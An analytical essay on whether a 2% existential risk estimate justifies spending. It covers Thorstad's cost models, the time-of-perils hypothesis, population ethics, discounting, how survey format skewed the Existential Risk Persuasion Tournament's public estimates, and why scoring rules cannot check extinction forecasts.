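Thorstad compares costs for a $250 billion biosecurity program that Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie imagined in 2017. They assumed that it would cut biological risk by 1% of its level and that a million years of humanity's future were at stake. On their most alarming estimate of biological risk, 0.5% to 2% a century, the program costs between 13 cents and $5 per year of life. Thorstad limits its effect to one century and assumes a total existential risk of 20% in every century, which raises the cost to between $250 and $1,000. At a total risk of 2%, his method gives $25 to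 $100, where the $25 assumes that the entire 2% is biological. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100, so the program looks competitive. On the two lower estimates of biological risk, it costs at least $3,500 per year of life and would be a poor buy for a donor.

The model treats every century as equally valuable, but later ones might be better or more populous. *High risk, low reward*, a later version of Thorstad's paper, considers several patterns of growth. If value grows in proportion to time, so that the hundredth century is worth 100 of ours, removing a 2% risk gains as much value as 50 present centuries. If value grows with the square of time, so that the hundredth century is worth 10,000 of ours, the gain is 4,950. For a 20% risk, the gains are 5 and 45. Thorstad concludes that people who think the risk is very high will struggle to show that reducing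 it has astronomical value. People who put it at 2% will have less trouble if they can defend assuming that much growth. He doubts they can, since demographers expect the population to shrink eventually.

Reducing the risk in every future century helps less than one might think. If the risk is 2% per century, permanently cutting it by a tenth, to 1.8%, adds about five and a half centuries to humanity's expected survival time.

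### If the danger passes

The assumption that does most to keep the numbers astronomical is what Carl Sagan called the time of perils. On this hypothesis, existential risk is high now because humanity recently gained the power to destroy itself, but it will become very low if humanity survives long enough to learn to control that power.

Suppose the risk is 2% this century and 0.001% in each century afterward. A humanity that reaches safety can then expect about 100,000 more centuries, and removing this century's risk gains 2% of them, or 2,000. More generally, if the danger lasts *N* centuries and the later risk is *s*, the gain is

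*f v*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *f r*(1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1) × *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*.

The first term is at most one century. The second is the value of the safe future multiplied by the chance that this century's catastrophe would have been the only one to keep humanity from reaching safety.

| When the risk falls, and to what level per century | Centuries gained by removing a 2% risk now | Centuries gained by removing a 20% risk now |
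|---|---|---|
| It never falls | 1 | 1 |
| After one century, to 0.01% | 200 | 2,000 |
| After one century, to 0.001% | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| After ten centuries, to 0.001% | 1,670 | 2,680 |
| After fifty centuries, to 0.001% | 740 | 1.4 |

Thorstad stresses that the dangerous period must be short. He is right at the 20% risk per century he has in mind, since humanity would almost certainly not survive fifty centuries of it. At 2% per century, humanity would have more than a one-in-three chance of surviving that long. Someone with a 2% estimate can therefore allow for a long period of danger, and what matters to them is how low the risk eventually falls.

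Ord puts the risk from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at 1 in 10,000 over the next century. To reduce the total risk to 0.001%, humanity would have to eliminate nearly all the risk it creates and nine-tenths of the natural risk.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. Ord compares it to an adolescent who may yet acquire virtues such as prudence, patience and unity. Thorstad thinks this lacks detail. He argues that a world government would answer to at most twenty times as many people as a country with 5% of the world's population. It would therefore have at most twenty times the reason to care about existential risk, and the risk has to fall by much more than a factor of twenty. The inference from concern to risk isn't convincing, because the two need not move in proportion. A modest increase in concern might be enough to ban a dangerous kind of experiment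 altogether. But Thorstad is right that nobody has explained how greater wisdom would keep the risk so low for thousands of centuries.

In Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 economic model, existential risk rises with the output of consumer goods, *C*, and falls with the output of safety, *H*, so that it is proportional to *C*^*ε* × *H*^(−*β*). As people get richer, another purchase adds less to their lives, while their lives become more valuable to them. A society that allocated its resources well would therefore move workers and research from consumption into safety, and under a range of conditions the risk would rise for a time and then fall toward zero. *High risk, low reward* treats this as one of the best arguments for the hypothesis but raises two problems. The first is that most of the risk that worries people comes from technology, not consumption, and safety research can itself create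 dangerous technology, such as an asteroid deflection system that could also steer asteroids toward the Earth. The second is that societies may not allocate resources well, because each country gains from safety that others pay for and the people with the most to gain haven't been born.

The argument from settling other planets is weaker, at least for the next few centuries. A Martian colony would protect humanity from an asteroid, but a hostile superintelligence that had taken over the Earth could probably deal with the colony easily. Colonies many light-years apart would be safer, but they are millennia away.

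AI itself might end the danger, for instance by putting civilization under the control of a single system able to manage the other risks. Thorstad sets this possibility aside as too complicated for his paper, which is a significant omission for anyone whose 2% estimate comes mostly from AI. A commenter on the forum essay *The discount rate is not zero* argues that well-designed AI systems could enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years and would vastly outnumber any rogue system that appeared. Another reader doubts that they could fend off misaligned AI so consistently and thinks the risk from misaligned AI alone might be 1% to 5% a century.

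The essay argues that risk will never approach zero, because old threats persist, new technologies add more, and dangerous tools become cheaper and easier to get. It puts the long-run risk at 1 in 10,000 a year, about 1% a century, which would give humanity an expected 8,200 more years and roughly a trillion more people.

The arguments for a time of perils are speculative, but they don't have to be conclusive. The first commenter points out that if a lasting safe state is even 50% likely, the expected future is nearly as long, on a logarithmic scale, as if it were certain. If someone gives a 10% chance that the risk per century falls to 0.001% after this century, and otherwise expects it to stay at 2% forever, then for them removing this century's risk is worth 0.1 × 2,000 + 0.9 × 1, or about 200 centuries. At a 1% chance it is worth about 21. The safe future accounts for most of this value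 unless its probability is below about 1 in 2,000, and Thorstad's objections don't seem strong enough to justify such confidence. They do show that the large numbers depend on a possibility that may be unlikely, which will trouble anyone who distrusts small probabilities of enormous gains.

### Long futures and short reprieves

Preventing extinction at one point in time may be worth much less than a long future, even if a long future is possible. If humanity would otherwise have died out in 2049, a measure that keeps the last survivor alive until 2050 prevents extinction in 2049 but hardly makes a million-year civilization more likely. A skeptic can argue that most efforts to prevent extinction resemble this one, because it is easier to make a terrible future slightly less terrible than to make it magnificent.

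Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, connects this to an old puzzle about death. When a bus kills a young woman who stepped off the curb without looking, we could compare her death with the few more weeks she might have lived if the crash had only gravely injured her. Most people instead compare it with the decades she would have had if she had stayed on the curb.

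The right comparison for a policy depends on what the policy does. A laboratory rule that stops a pathogen from escaping preserves whatever prospects the world already had, while a bunker that keeps a hundred people alive after the pathogen has killed everyone else may only postpone extinction. If one averted catastrophe in a hundred leads to the safe future and the rest gain nothing, the expected gain falls from 2,000 centuries to 20, which is still far from negligible.

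### People who may never exist

Someone with a person-affecting view rejects the argument regardless of these numbers, because they hold that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, Roberts (2025) considers a third child whom the author could have had but never did. It is hard to name anyone who is worse off because that child was never born. If the same is true of all the generations that extinction would prevent, their absence is not a loss either.

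*The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* distinguishes a version of the person-affecting view that counts only people who exist now from one that counts everyone who will exist whatever we do. On the first version, a bomb timed to go off in a thousand years harms nobody who counts. The second version counts the bomb's victims, but not the descendants they would have had.

Beckstead and colleagues reply that creating people can clearly be bad for them, for example when a child is certain to suffer from painful diseases and die young. If existence could harm a child but never benefit one, they argue, it would be wrong to have any children, because every child runs some risk of a terrible life and nothing could make up for that risk. Antinatalists accept that conclusion. Roberts explains that, on their view, humanity would be obliged to choose extinction even if all later people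 would have been happy and made nobody else worse off.

People who hold the view could avoid that conclusion by saying that the good things in a child's life can make up for the bad things without giving anyone a reason to have the child. A couple would then be free to have a child who will probably be happy, and equally free not to.

Parfit found a more serious difficulty for person-affecting views. Large policies change who meets whom and when people have children, so after a few generations these policies change who exists. A policy that leaves dangerous waste for people three centuries from now may be worse for none of them, since they would never have been born without it. Most people still think the policy is wrong, but it is hard to explain why on a person-affecting view. Parfit admitted that he had no complete theory of his own, so this difficulty counts against the view but doesn't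 settle the matter.

Those who keep the view can still think a 2% risk is intolerable. They can count only the deaths of people alive today, but those were enough to justify Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package. They need some other reason to agree with Parfit that a war that kills everyone is far worse than one that kills 99%. Mogensen mentions one, the idea that humanity is a valuable thing that already exists and is worth conserving, as a language or a forest might be.

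### Would the future be good?

More lives are a gain only if they are worth living. When Parfit returned to the subject in 2011, he leaned toward optimism but wrote only that our descendants "might" make the future very good. The philosopher David Benatar thinks it would be better if there were no more conscious life. Other writers would see some good in human extinction because people treat animals badly, and humanity might treat digital minds no better.

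In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) imagines a 1% risk of extinction this century, a 1 in 100,000 chance of a billion years of bliss for 10 billion people, and a 1 in 10 million chance of a billion years of equally intense misery. Nearly all the remaining probability goes to a mediocre future. Suppose a donation cuts the extinction risk by 0.001 percentage points and makes each of the other futures proportionally more likely. Because bliss is a hundred times as likely as misery, the donation gains about a billion years of blissful life on average.

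But Pettigrew denies that morality requires us to go by the average. It seems reasonable to prefer 30 units of something for certain to a 50% chance of 100. One way to model this caution is to square the probability of doing at least as well as each outcome, which makes the gamble worth 0.25 × 100 = 25. The same rule shrinks the weight on bliss from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 billion and doubles the weight on misery to 2 in 10 million. Misery then outweighs bliss by 2,000 to 1, so the cautious person should want extinction to become more likely.

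Pettigrew expects many readers to treat this result as proof that something is wrong with the premises, but doesn't take a side. The result also depends on numbers that nobody knows. If misery were a hundred times less likely, the same cautious rule would favor preventing extinction. A person who fears a miserable future can also work to prevent it instead of hastening extinction. Such a future would itself be an existential catastrophe, so even a pessimist has reason to reduce the part of a 2% risk that comes from outcomes like permanent tyranny.

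### Discounting

Economists routinely give future benefits less weight than present ones. If they do so because they think later people matter less, even a low discount rate makes distant generations count for almost nothing. At 1% a year, according to *The discount rate is not zero*, a million people living 1,500 years from now count for a third as much as one person today. At that rate, an endless future with a constant population would be worth only as much as a hundred years of the present.

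Many philosophers find it hard to defend giving a person's suffering less weight just because it happens later. They don't object to discounting for the chance that later people will never exist. Thorstad's model already includes that discount, so adding a separate allowance for extinction would count the same risk twice. If the risk might fall, the futures where it is low matter most, because distant generations have a real chance of existing only in those futures.

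### A cut from 2.0% to 1.9% on each view

We can see how much these disputes matter by comparing the value of a small cut in risk under each view. The last column of the table gives the cut that $100 billion would have to achieve to match giving the same money to a charity that saves a life for $5,000. We again assume that a future century holds 10 billion lives.

| Who counts, and what happens later | Lives saved in expectation by a 0.1-point cut | Cut needed to match $5,000 per life |
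|---|---|---|
| Only people alive today | 8.2 million | 1 in 410 |
| Everyone, discounted at 1% a year; no later risk | 10 million | 1 in 500 |
| Everyone; risk stays at 2% | 500 million | 1 in 25,000 |
| Everyone; 10% chance that risk falls to 0.001% after this century, otherwise 2% | 100 billion | 1 in 5 million |
| Everyone; risk certain to fall to 0.001% after this century | 1 trillion | 1 in 50 million |

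The comparison with the charity may be unfair, because a child saved from malaria can have descendants too. *The discount rate is not zero* puts the number of descendants at 93 over humanity's expected future. If saving a child enlarged every later generation in proportion, counting descendants on both sides would cancel almost all of the advantage of reducing existential risk, and the required cut would return to roughly 1 in 400 in every row. Saving a child probably doesn't have that effect, because parents tend to have fewer children when more of them survive, and land and other resources may limit the population in the long run. Later births can therefore make up for some deaths, but not for extinction, which leaves nobody to have children.

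In every row, a 2% risk is worth a serious effort to reduce, and rich governments, which pay millions of dollars to save a life, should fund much smaller reductions in it than the table requires for a donor. If the 2% risk is permanent, a donor has good reason to fund work on existential risk but should still compare it with other causes. That work far outweighs other causes only in the last two rows, where the size of the estimate hardly matters. If risk is certain to fall after this century, removing a one-in-a-million danger would save a billion lives in expectation, six times as many as removing the entire 2% would save among people alive today.

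## Can people tell two percent from one in a million?

A 2% risk is 20,000 times as large as a one-in-a-million risk. Counting only people alive today, a 2% risk of extinction means 164 million expected deaths, while a one-in-a-million risk means 8,200. Almost any decision about the risk depends on which figure is closer to the truth. But when researchers asked the same sample of people about the risk in two different ways, the typical answers differed by a factor of several hundred thousand.

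### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The researchers were running the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that he and the psychologist Philip Tetlock had looked for a systematic survey of such estimates and found none. People most often cited Ord's figures, which were one person's opinion. Karger and his colleagues spent about six months on definitions alone. They defined extinction, for instance, as fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

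Participants first made forecasts on their own. They revised them in teams of people like themselves, then in teams that mixed experts with superforecasters, and finally after seeing what other teams had said. They explained their reasoning at each stage, in more than five million words altogether, and could earn bonuses for persuading others. These were the median forecasts for 2100 at the end of the tournament:

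| Event by 2100 (forecasts made in 2022) | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | About 0.004% |
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 12% | 2% |

For AI and nuclear war, specialists in each subject gave much higher figures than the superforecasters. But experts and superforecasters agreed about natural causes, where the geological record gives some idea of how often large asteroids hit the Earth. Karger takes this as evidence that the experts weren't simply worse at handling small numbers. It is some evidence, but agreeing on a risk that astronomers have already estimated is easier than estimating a new one.

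Months of argument changed little. The AI experts' median estimate for extinction by AI fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap halved in percentage points, but the experts' figure was still about eight times as high, down from twelve times. Karger doubts that persuasion caused even this change, since the experts may have been reacting to the news.

Some participants blamed the format. One, commenting on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the subject in the meantime. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. But better conditions may not have helped, since the 22 people in the institute's later adversarial collaboration on AI barely changed their views after spending perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the subject.

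Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that participants looked for evidence to support what they already believed, because nobody would soon prove their forecasts for 2100 wrong. The paper points out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. This isn't strong evidence for the suspicion, because anyone who sincerely thought the danger was decades away would forecast the same way. The worried participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was, which is harder to explain without some bias.

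The choice of experts matters too. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that takes existential risk unusually seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The two groups did about equally well on the 38 short-range questions covered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, so short-range accuracy doesn't settle which group to believe.

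### Five percent or one in 15 million

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates it had found online. When it asked them for percentages, the median answer was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fall between those of the superforecasters and the experts, and Karger at first thought the tournament might have been unnecessary.

The institute then gave the same sample a different form, which began with ten events and their probabilities. These included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning at some point in their life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of extinction. The median answer was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for AI.

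The estimated risk from any cause had fallen by a factor of 750,000, and the estimated risk from AI by a factor of 600,000. Using the government's value of a statistical life, removing a 2% risk is worth up to $284,000 to each American, while removing a 1 in 30 million risk is worth 47 cents.

The new form changed both the answer format and the examples people saw beforehand, so comparing the surveys can't show how much each change contributed. The format could matter by itself. One reader of the institute's announcement observed that people mostly see one-in-X odds for very unlikely things, such as winning the lottery, and percentages for things like elections, where the chances are between 5% and 95%. To this reader, a 0.1% chance of extinction sounds low and a 1-in-1,000 chance sounds high, although they are the same. Percentages also make very small answers awkward to write. Someone who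 wants to say "hardly any chance, but not zero" and thinks in whole numbers will write 1%, which is 10,000 times one in a million.

The examples could affect answers through anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift toward a number they have just seen. Karger's team tested this by repeating the survey without the rarest events on the list. Several respondents then gave the lowest remaining probability, so their answers evidently depended on the list. Karger suggests that they may have had no idea how small the number should be, or may have used the bottom of the list to say that they thought the risk was very low. In the second case, their answers weren't credences, and neither were the same people's answers of 2% or 5%.

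More fundamentally, many people may not know what small probabilities mean in either format. Karger thinks people who name a low number often can't tell 2% from 1 in 300,000. His example is Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission. In a podcast interview, she called herself an optimist about AI and then put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%.

An experiment with four groups could separate these causes. Two groups would answer in percentages and two in one-in-X odds, and one group of each pair would see rare examples first. If the format is responsible, people answering in odds would give tiny estimates even without the examples. If the examples are responsible, people answering in percentages would also give lower estimates after seeing them. The researchers could also test whether respondents understand small numbers by asking each group about rare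 events whose frequency is known. Readers of the announcement proposed parts of this design, and one suggested keeping the one-in-X format but replacing the rare events with common ones, such as a die landing on five or an American dying in a car accident.

The extra help given to respondents in the second survey did not necessarily bring their answers closer to the truth. Experts and superforecasters put the risk from natural causes alone at 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000. The typical respondent's answer of 1 in 15 million for all causes together is 600 times lower. Unless these groups greatly overestimated the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes, that answer is much too low. There is no comparable check for the 5% answer.

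The respondents were more consistent about the relative size of the risks. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first survey and 50% in the second. The respondents seem to have had an opinion about AI's share of the danger but almost none about its total size.

### Would experts give different answers too?

Karger said in September 2024 that the institute had not yet tried the second form on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on them, because most of the experts had opinions about these risks before the tournament began and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities.

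A critic replied that a smaller effect could still be enormous. If the new form lowered the superforecasters' estimates by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by a factor of 10,000, their median estimates of extinction by AI would be about 1 in 260,000 and 1 in 330,000, respectively. The institute's employee would then have been right, and hardly anyone would cite the results as a reason to worry.

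The tournament gives some reason to doubt that the effect would be so large. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2030 at 0.0001%, or one in a million, so most of them were willing to write very small percentages when they thought them appropriate. Their median for 2100 was still 0.38%. That figure can't be explained by forecasters being unable to think of a number below 1%, though it may still be a poor estimate.

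### Why people both ignore and inflate small chances

*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023) explains that people usually ignore a very unlikely event altogether, but give it too much weight once somebody asks them to think about it. This makes small probabilities hard to study, because asking about them changes what the researcher wants to measure. A person might go for years without thinking about human extinction and then say in a survey that its probability is 5%.

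The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described both tendencies in 1979. In 1992 they published a formula for the second. They asked 25 graduate students to choose between gambles with stated probabilities and sums of money, and worked out how heavily each probability seemed to count in the choices. For losses, a probability *p* received the weight

*w*(*p*) = *p*^0.69 / [*p*^0.69 + (1 − *p*)^0.69]^(1/0.69).

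If people used expected value, the weight would equal the probability. With this formula, a 50% chance of a loss counts as 45%, a 10% chance as 17% and a 2% chance as about 6%. The cyclist's expected loss of $12 would feel like about $37, so insurance at $30 would seem like a bargain.

At one in a million, the formula gives a weight of about 1 in 14,000, which is 72 times the actual probability. A 2% risk would then feel about 860 times as serious as a one-in-a-million risk, though it is 20,000 times as likely. The smallest probability in the experiment was 1%, so this stretches the formula well beyond the evidence. Kahneman and Tversky thought behavior near zero was erratic, with people exaggerating some tiny chances and ignoring others.

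The formula describes the students' choices rather than their beliefs, since the experimenters had told them the probabilities. So someone who sincerely believes the chance of catastrophe is 2% may react as if it were 6%. This doesn't mean that someone who reports a 2% credence really has a lower one, or that we should shrink the estimate to correct for the bias.

People make the opposite mistake when they learn about a risk from experience. In a 2004 experiment, Ralph Hertwig and colleagues offered participants a choice between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. When participants read the probabilities, 64% chose the certain loss. When they learned by pressing buttons and watching the results, only 28% did, mainly because small samples often contain no rare events. Someone who tries the gamble seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the large loss, and will naturally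 conclude that the gamble is safe.

This problem is especially severe for existential catastrophe. If the risk is 2% a century, someone who lives to 100 has a 98% chance of never seeing a catastrophe, and nobody would be around to learn from an extinction. Nearly everyone will therefore learn from experience to ignore the risk, whether it is 2% or one in a million. A written description may then make them overreact to it.

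### How much does precision matter in ordinary forecasting?

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately thought the plan had about a 30% chance of success. In their written report to President Kennedy, they said only that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean the odds were good. Many analysts still prefer such phrases because they think numbers would suggest more knowledge than anyone has.

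*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested this belief on 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, the tournament that first identified superforecasters. A total of 1,832 people made these forecasts between 2011 and 2015, on 380 questions such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

The test measured accuracy by the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.4² = 0.16 if the event happens and 0.6² = 0.36 if it doesn't. Friedman and colleagues divided the probability scale into bins, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin and calculated the scores again. If the extra detail in the original forecasts was only noise, this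 rounding would not make the scores worse.

They chose the bins to match the language of intelligence reports. Two bins correspond to phrases like "we judge", which mean only that something is more likely than not. Three bins correspond to low, moderate and high confidence, and seven correspond to official vocabularies that run from "remote" to "almost certain". The table shows the average percentage increase in the Brier score from rounding, so a higher percentage means a greater loss of accuracy.

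| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters | Untrained people working alone | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bins | 31.4% | 15.0% | 562% |
| 3 bins | 11.8% | 5.9% | 236% |
| 7 equal bins | 1.9% | 0.5% | 40.4% |
| 7 unequal bins, from the 2015 official guidelines | 0.7% | 0.5% | 6.1% |

Even the untrained forecasters lost accuracy, but superforecasters lost by far the most. The median increase in their error scores was 142% with two bins and 10% with seven equal ones, still more than any other group's. The increases are so large partly because superforecasters' original scores were close to zero, so a small added error could raise them by a large percentage. On average, a superforecaster could usefully distinguish about 11 bins. People who had an hour of training in probability, or who worked in teams, also made finer distinctions. Education and skill with numbers made little difference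 once Friedman and colleagues accounted for forecasting skill.

The results near zero are more mixed. The lowest of the seven equal bins runs from 0% to 14%, so rounding turns a forecast of 2% into 7%. This made superforecasters' scores in that range 86% worse on average, so the differences between their low forecasts carried information. For forecasters as a whole, the average score became 3.4% worse, but the median score improved slightly. *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2015), an earlier draft of the study, covers a narrower bin of 1% to 5%. Replacing every forecast in that bin with the midpoint improved many of them, because people had been too sure that the events wouldn't happen.

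None of this shows that anyone can tell 2% from one in a million. With 11 equal bins, both numbers fall in the lowest one. The Brier score barely differs between them either. If a forecaster says "one in a million" about many events that each have a 2% chance, their average score will be worse than that of someone who correctly says 2% by about 0.02², or 0.0004. The median score in the study was 0.121, so an error by a factor of 20,000 would be hard to detect among ordinary errors.

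The forecasters also had advantages that nobody has with existential risk. They made their predictions an average of 76 days before the questions closed, and soon afterward they learned whether they were right. They could also look up how often similar things had happened before. The study is a good reason to prefer a skilled forecaster's "2%" to "a small chance" for next month's election, but a much weaker reason to do so for an unprecedented catastrophe that might happen in 2090.

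### Asking in better ways

Researchers can at least use rare events with known frequencies to test which ways of asking work best. In the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of roughly 1 in 50,000. So examples don't always push people toward tiny numbers.

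One success is weak evidence, and Karger said he didn't know whether examples help on average. Pavel Atanasov, one of his collaborators, was leading a larger experiment to find out. By September 2024 it had collected forecasts from a few hundred people, and some ways of asking about unlikely events seemed to give more accurate answers than others. A method that works for bee stings still may not make forecasts of extinction accurate, because it can help people put their beliefs into numbers but can't give them evidence they lack.

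Until there are better results, researchers can guard against format effects by using more than one format in a survey. If half the respondents answer in percentages and half in one-in-X odds, and the lists of examples end at different points, the differences between the groups will show how much the answers depend on the format. A survey with only one format can't reveal this effect, and the public's 5% estimate looked reasonable until the institute asked again in another format.

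Asking for comparisons also seems promising, since the public's view of AI's share of the danger persisted when the question format changed. Morris describes a plan to name a familiar risk, such as death by lightning, and ask whether the catastrophe is more or less likely. One reader suggested having people first choose an order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then a number within that range. The same reader proposed showing people what their answers imply and letting them revise. For example, someone who gives 1% for extinction from any biological cause and 0.8% for extinction from natural pandemics would learn that they had attributed 80% of the biological risk to natural pandemics.

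Another reader suspected that many forecasters in the tournament hadn't pictured extinction. A disaster that kills 99% of humanity leaves about 80 million people alive. To leave fewer than 5,000, it would have to kill more than 99.9999%. Breaking the question into steps makes this harder to overlook. The superforecasters' medians for AI were 2% for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity and 0.38% for extinction, which implies that roughly one such disaster in five would cause extinction. The experts' medians imply about one in four. Anyone who finds those proportions too high has reason to lower their estimate of extinction or raise their estimate of the smaller disaster. But people who split a question into many steps easily forget some of the ways the event could happen.

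Other methods require people to imagine too much. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities (2013)* describes an attempt to get probabilities from specialists in cancer of the esophagus. The specialists disliked marking probabilities on a line from 0 to 1, and tended to space their marks to look neat. They found it nearly impossible to picture a hundred patients with a particular set of characteristics, because the disease is rare in the Netherlands, and they thought comparisons with lotteries were unrealistic or unethical. Forecasters would probably find it at least as hard to imagine a thousand copies of the Earth.

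Numbers can also make people overconfident. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* found in experiments that national security professionals became more overconfident when they put their own estimates into numbers, mostly those who were poor at estimating. But professionals who received numerical estimates from others became more cautious about risky actions and more willing to wait for further information. This is a reason to train people before asking them for numbers, not to go back to phrases like "a fair chance".

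A person with a 2% estimate can try the comparisons alone. An American's lifetime chance of dying in a car accident is about 1 in 100, so a 2% catastrophe is about twice as likely. It is also 6,000 times as likely as the same American's death by lightning, whereas a one-in-a-million catastrophe would be less than a third as likely as that death. Someone who can't believe either comparison can try events in between, until they find one where they can't say whether it or the catastrophe is more likely.

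## Can an estimate of two percent ever be checked?

The usual way to check a probability is to count how often the event happens. An insurer who thinks thieves take 2% of bicycles each year can track a few thousand bicycles for a year and count the thefts. An estimate of existential catastrophe can't be checked this way, because there aren't thousands of civilizations to observe. Even where counting is possible, checking a small probability takes many observations.

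Suppose the risk of some event is either 1% or 2% in every trial. Telling the two apart takes about 800 independent trials, if we accept a 5% chance of mistaking 1% for 2% and a 20% chance of failing to detect a real 2%. On average, 800 trials produce 8 events at 1% and 16 at 2%. With many fewer trials, chance variation can easily hide the difference. If each trial is a century, the test takes 80,000 years.

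If the risk of catastrophe is a constant 2% per century, the chance of *n* centuries passing without one is 0.98^*n*. That chance first drops below 5% when *n* reaches 149, so rejecting the estimate at the usual 5% significance level would take 149 centuries without a catastrophe.

A century without an existential catastrophe is only weak evidence against a 2% estimate. Suppose someone thinks a risk of 2% per century and a risk of 0.1% are equally likely. Under Bayes' rule, the odds between two hypotheses change by the ratio of the probabilities of what happened under each. After a century of survival that ratio is 0.98/0.999, or about 0.98, so the person's credence in the 2% hypothesis falls from 50% to 49.5%. A catastrophe would multiply the odds by 20, raising the credence in that hypothesis to 95% for anyone who survived.

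Forecasters can get more trials by pooling different events. Someone who has said "2%" about 800 unrelated events can see whether roughly 16 of them happened. This tests the forecaster rather than any one estimate, and it helps check an estimate of existential catastrophe only if skill at forecasting elections or earthquakes carries over.

### What scoring rules reward

Tournaments usually mark forecasts with a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster does best, on average, by stating their true credence. The Brier score, which squares the difference between forecast and outcome, is one. If the true probability is *p* and the forecast is *q*, the error costs (*q* − *p*)² on average. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Here the average cost of the error is

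*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)].

| Forecast, when the true probability is 2% | Average cost in Brier score | Average cost in log score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0009 | 0.012 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.004 |
| 0.1% | 0.0004 | 0.04 |
| One in a million | 0.0004 | 0.18 |
| Zero | 0.0004 | Infinite |

MacKay (2025) explains in *Who has the best probabilities?* that the Brier score gives an error of one percentage point the same penalty whether the true probability is 2% or 50%. Under the log score, the penalty for a small error is inversely proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), so it is about 13 times as large at 2% as at 50%.

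The Brier score can also favor a reckless forecast over a cautious one. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, studied events with a probability of about 1 in 1,000, similar to the estimated chance of a strong earthquake near L'Aquila in the days before one struck in 2009. They point out that, on average, a forecast of zero gets a better Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true probability. In the table, zero gets a smaller penalty than 5%. *The problem with the Brier score* gives a starker example, in which a forecast of zero beats one of 25% for an event with a 10% chance. For these reasons, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the log score to anyone who cares whether a probability is very low or extremely low.

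Neither score gives a forecaster much reason to work on small probabilities. A week of research that improves a forecast from 1% to 2% gains 0.0001 in Brier score or 0.004 in log score. Prizes can make the incentives worse. If a tournament covers 20 unrelated dangers, each with a 2% chance, there is a 67% chance that none of them happens, in which case someone who answers zero every time beats an honest rival under either score. MacKay warns that a winner-takes-all prize removes the incentive for honesty even when the score is proper.

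Public opinion has the opposite bias. People mostly look back at forecasts after a disaster, and *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that even the most skillful forecasters look bad then. If an event with an estimated 2% chance occurs, the person who gave that estimate seems to have missed it, and someone who predicts disaster every year seems wise.

### Nobody left to keep score

People can mark a forecast of extinction only if extinction hasn't happened, so a forecaster who cares only about marks should say zero whatever they believe. MacKay describes a payment scheme for earthquake forecasters that shows the problem. The forecaster gives up a share of their normal pay equal to the forecast and, if an earthquake occurs, also pays a penalty that is larger the lower the forecast was. Someone who says 2% loses 2% of their pay if there is no earthquake and almost four times their pay if there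 is one. If the event is extinction, nobody will ever collect the penalty, so the forecaster gives up the 2% for nothing.

Catastrophes short of extinction can be just as hard to confirm. In a 2023 study, the Forecasting Research Institute counted a collapse as unrecoverable if the population stayed below 1 million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

Markets can't price extinction risk either. A contract that pays $1 if humanity dies out is worthless, because nobody could spend the dollar. A contract that pays $1 if humanity survives pays in every case where money is of any use, so its price doesn't reflect the risk. A worried person could borrow $100 now and promise to repay it with interest if people still exist in 75 years. At 2% annual interest, the repayment would be about $442 with no risk of extinction and $451 with a 2% risk over that period.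 The $9 difference is tiny compared with the uncertainty about inflation and whether anyone will honor the debt.

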